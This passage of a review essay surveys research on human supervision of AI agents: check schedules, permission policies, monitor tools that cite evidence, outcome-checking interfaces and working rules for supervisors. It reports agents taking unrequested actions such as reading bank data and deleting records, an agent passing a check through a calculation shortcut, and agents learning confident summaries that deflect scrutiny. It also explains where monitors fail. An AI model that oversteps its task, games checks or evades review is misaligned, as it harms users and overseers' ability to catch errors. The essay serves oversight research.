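The best schedule of checks depends heavily on the agent's reliability. If the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, checking once at the end takes about 33 seconds and checking twice takes 48.

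Zhou and colleagues tested the model's schedules on 48 people, who supervised simulated agents doing online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Each person did every type of task twice, once with a check only at the end and once with intermediate checks as well. Intermediate checks cut the average time from 265 seconds to 229 (13.54%), and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. The checks reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

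The simulated agents made many mistakes. The model used an assumed accuracy of 87.5% to 93% per step, and six of each person's seven trials contained an error. A more reliable agent would leave less time to save.

The experiment compared times and preferences, so it doesn't show that intermediate checks help people catch more errors, though most participants believed the checks helped them do so. The model assumes that users always recognise a wrong result when they check it, but in the earlier study people failed to identify an error in five of 40 trials.

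In the sales report example, suppose the developer recognises only 40% of errors, about the rate at which participants fixed silent defects in an agent's code. With one check at the end, about 21% of reports would still be wrong when she accepts them. A second check would reduce this to about 17% if she is as likely to catch an early error on the second look as on the first. The second check helps little if she misses the error both times for the same reason.

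The model also measures every mistake in units of time, which makes no sense for a deletion that nobody can undo. Zhou and colleagues suggest compulsory checks for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is, and these checks have to come before the action.

### Rules written in advance

A supervisor could decide beforehand what an agent may do, instead of answering its requests one by one. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested this on 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised 18 scripted actions by an AI personal assistant. Eleven of the actions were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven went beyond those tasks and included reading bank transactions and permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

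One group decided on every action. A second group decided only on the ten actions that an AI model referred to them, which included all seven unrequested ones. The third group first wrote rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

The first group, who decided on everything, blocked 60% of the unrequested actions, the second group blocked 54%, and the group with rules blocked 40%. After adjustment, the rules group's rate was 20.1 percentage points below the first group's. The rules group's rate did not differ reliably from the second group's after correction for multiple comparisons.

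The rules had little effect because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which sent the decision back to them later. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that decided on everything.

Selection could explain some of that gap, since people who had chosen "never" no longer saw those requests. But even counting the actions that the rules blocked automatically, the rules group let through 60% of unrequested actions. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel that the risky cases were already under control, though the experiment didn't test this.

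An unrequested action is not necessarily harmful. In the group that decided on everything, 88% of people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and many may have been glad of the help. The timesheet deletion is a better test, with an approval rate of 35% in that group and 59% among people whose rule was to ask.

Rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 11. People with rules took 129 seconds in total, including the time spent writing the rules, and people who decided on everything took 142 seconds, which is not a reliable difference. People in all three groups felt equally in control, although their protection differed.

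Under a rule to "ask before deleting", the developer would get the same request about "orders_archive" as before. A rule to "never delete business records" would block the deletion without requiring her to decide, as long as the software could identify the table as containing such records.

Software can also try to learn a supervisor's rules. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) presents a coding agent that asks less often about the kinds of changes a developer has approved before. In a test on 11 file changes with a simulated cautious developer, the agent asked about all four changes that an AI judge thought needed review, and about two that the judge thought did not. Claude Code, given the same preferences as written instructions, asked about two of the four. The method depends on developers reviewing changes before they approve them, because approving by reflex would teach the agent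 to stop asking.

### Linking choices to evidence

An agent makes many choices that it never mentions. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a tool to find the important ones and show users the evidence. The tool uses fixed rules to divide an agent's record into small pieces, such as a command with its result, and to note where each piece came from. It also uses fixed rules to group the pieces by activity, so that a request, the agent's actions and its reply appear together. An AI model, called the monitor, then reads the groups, picks out choices that the user should verify and cites the pieces that support each finding.

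For the shop's database, a finding might read, "The agent treated the absence of writes as proof that nobody uses the table." The developer could open the cited query, see that the agent had checked only for writes, and know which query to run herself.

Sun and colleagues tested eight AI models as monitors, with and without the tool, on three sets of 100 examples. In the first set, they deleted requirements from a program's documentation, and the monitor had to find the behaviour that the documentation no longer covered. In the second, they changed five behaviours in each program in ways that its existing tests didn't detect. The third set came from real coding sessions in which the user later objected to a decision the agent had made. The monitor saw only what happened before the objection.

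On average, monitors cited at least one of the right pieces of evidence in 56% of the real sessions, up from 51%. On the altered programs, the tool raised the average score for locating the changed code from 0.41 to 0.56 out of 1. The score for understanding what had changed rose only from 0.41 to 0.44, so a monitor can point to the right line and still misjudge its importance.

These tests scored AI models, so they don't show whether people would catch more errors with the tool. Sun and colleagues also describe five research tasks in which OpenAI's agent Codex disclosed a problem only when it had the tool. In one, a check of a connection to an outside service had passed because the program reused a saved response. These examples show how the tool could help, but five are too few to show how often it would. Monitors still missed the relevant evidence in more than 40% of the real sessions,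 so an empty list of findings shouldn't reassure a user.

In *Task-State Governance*, Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) propose that users supervise results instead of steps. Their interface, TaskVM, shows what the user wants to change, what must stay the same and what the applications currently display. A separate model checks fresh screenshots before the task counts as finished, so the agent can't declare success on its own. The interface also marks which actions the user can reverse.

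In an experiment with 37 people, TaskVM increased trust in the agent and people's sense that they could recover from mistakes, compared with a chat interface. The researchers replayed the same outcomes in both interfaces, so people trusted the agent more even though it had performed no better. That could be a problem if people keep trusting it when the checks that justify their trust are gone. In a separate automated test of 36 tasks, TaskVM satisfied more of the user's conditions but used more computation. It can protect only what the user has listed and what appears on a screen.

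Both tools rely on records of actions or their visible results, which are stronger evidence than an agent's account of its reasons. Passi and Singh call such accounts a poor substitute for records because an account can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

### Rules for the people who supervise

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that better interfaces can't be enough, because supervising agents wears down the attention and skills that supervision requires. They propose working rules for the people and organisations that use agents, but don't test any of these rules, and much of the most relevant evidence comes from other kinds of work.

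| Rule | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|
| Record your own judgement before seeing the agent's | Experiments on decisions made with AI advice found less over-reliance |
| Plant known errors in the agent's work | Experiments with coding agents used planted errors to measure people. In one, people fixed more silent defects after seeing their results, though practice may explain it |
| Take compulsory breaks | Laboratory studies of vigilance found that people can't keep an effective watch for much more than half an hour |
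| Rotate between tasks, or between working with and without AI | People in a flight simulation who alternated every ten minutes showed no lasting loss of performance |
| Practise the work regularly without the agent | Airline pilots' mental skills had weakened under automation, which shows the problem but doesn't test the cure |

The most direct evidence is for having supervisors record their own judgement before they see the system's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that designs which force people to think can reduce over-reliance on AI advice. Before the agent shows her its list, the developer could write down which kinds of table she would never delete. This takes time, and people may resent it. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users dislike systems that reduce over-reliance. Recording a judgement first therefore makes more sense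 for a few important decisions than for every command.

An employer could plant errors to measure whether a developer catches dangerous requests, which approval rates don't show. Real ones may be too rare to test her often, but one planted request each working day would give her employer about 20 tests a month. The software must never carry out a planted action. The planted errors must also resemble real mistakes, or people will learn to spot only the planted ones.

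Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewers who miss planted test items should take a break, change tasks or be retrained. They also propose tracking whether reviews get shorter while approval rates stay the same. They recognise that this is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge performance. They also recognise that people may start working to improve their scores. For example, a developer who knows that her manager counts missed test items may refuse anything unusual.

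Breaks can restore attention only to its starting level, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the planted commands even early in a session. There is a better case for having the developer practice without the agent. If she occasionally cleaned up the database herself, she would keep learning what its tables were for, which she needs to know when the agent proposes a deletion.

Mitchell and colleagues also want employers to reward careful review and to choose supervisors who know the work and do not benefit from approval. The developer does not meet the last condition because she is waiting for the storage that the deletion would free.

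### Objections to the working rules

Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that is still unfolding. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. The experiment on silent defects partly supports them, since people with more experience of AI agents were no better at finding the defects. Their own evidence is weaker. They cite recordings that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model, but we can infer little from this about whether a supervisor can recognise a bad deletion.

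Better tools, including some of those proposed, can solve only part of the problem. Explanations can be wrong, people rarely study them closely, and no interface can help an exhausted or unqualified supervisor. People caught no more errors with the redesigned record, which supports this caution.

The expectation that better-aligned models will make human oversight unnecessary depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, according to Mitchell and colleagues. They also warn of a feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, agents may learn to write confident summaries that discourage scrutiny. The mechanism is plausible, but they don't show it happening in the supervision of agents. They suggest auditing approvals against independent measures of how well people are supervising, which could reveal the loop if it developed.

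They say less about using a second AI model to check the agent's actions, which is a more immediate alternative to human review. Their list includes automated checks only for properties that "do not require judgement". Anthropic's checker does make judgements, and it blocked far more of the planted commands than people did. This suggests saving the working rules for decisions where the supervisor has information that the checker lacks.

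### Planning for the errors people miss

Passi and Singh assume that agents will sometimes fail and that people will miss some of the failures. Agents have to turn a goal into a plan and the plan into actions, and they can make mistakes at each step.

Their main evidence comes from a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on routine research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. Instead it used one fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer fell within the permitted range and the agent passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

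Reviewing a process helps if the reviewer compares the work with a standard they already know. This is consistent with the finding that people who looked at an agent's process were too easily reassured, because those people had mostly judged whether the plan was sensible. A plan to average the flies' speeds would also have looked sensible, but the error was in what the agent actually calculated.

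Even then, some errors are hard to notice. One of the laboratory's researchers described how an agent can move data between two programming languages that number items differently, one from zero and the other from one. Every label then shifts by one video frame, but the program runs without an error message and the graph still looks plausible.

Passi and Singh assign duties to the organisations that deploy agents as well as to the companies that build them. Before adopting an agent, an organisation should secure access to its records and the right to an independent review. It should decide what counts as an incident, including a correct answer reached by the wrong method. It should also name the people who can stop the agent, withdraw its passwords or order it to repeat the work, and give them enough time and training. Otherwise the nearest user takes the blame for a failure they had little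 chance of preventing.

The study covered one laboratory and did not test whether organisations that accept these duties suffer less harm. The approach still has an advantage over the other remedies, because some precautions work even when nobody notices the mistake in time. If the shop moved unwanted tables to cheap storage for thirteen months before deleting them, the yearly tax export would fail at least once while the data still existed. Someone in finance would complain, and the developer could restore the table.
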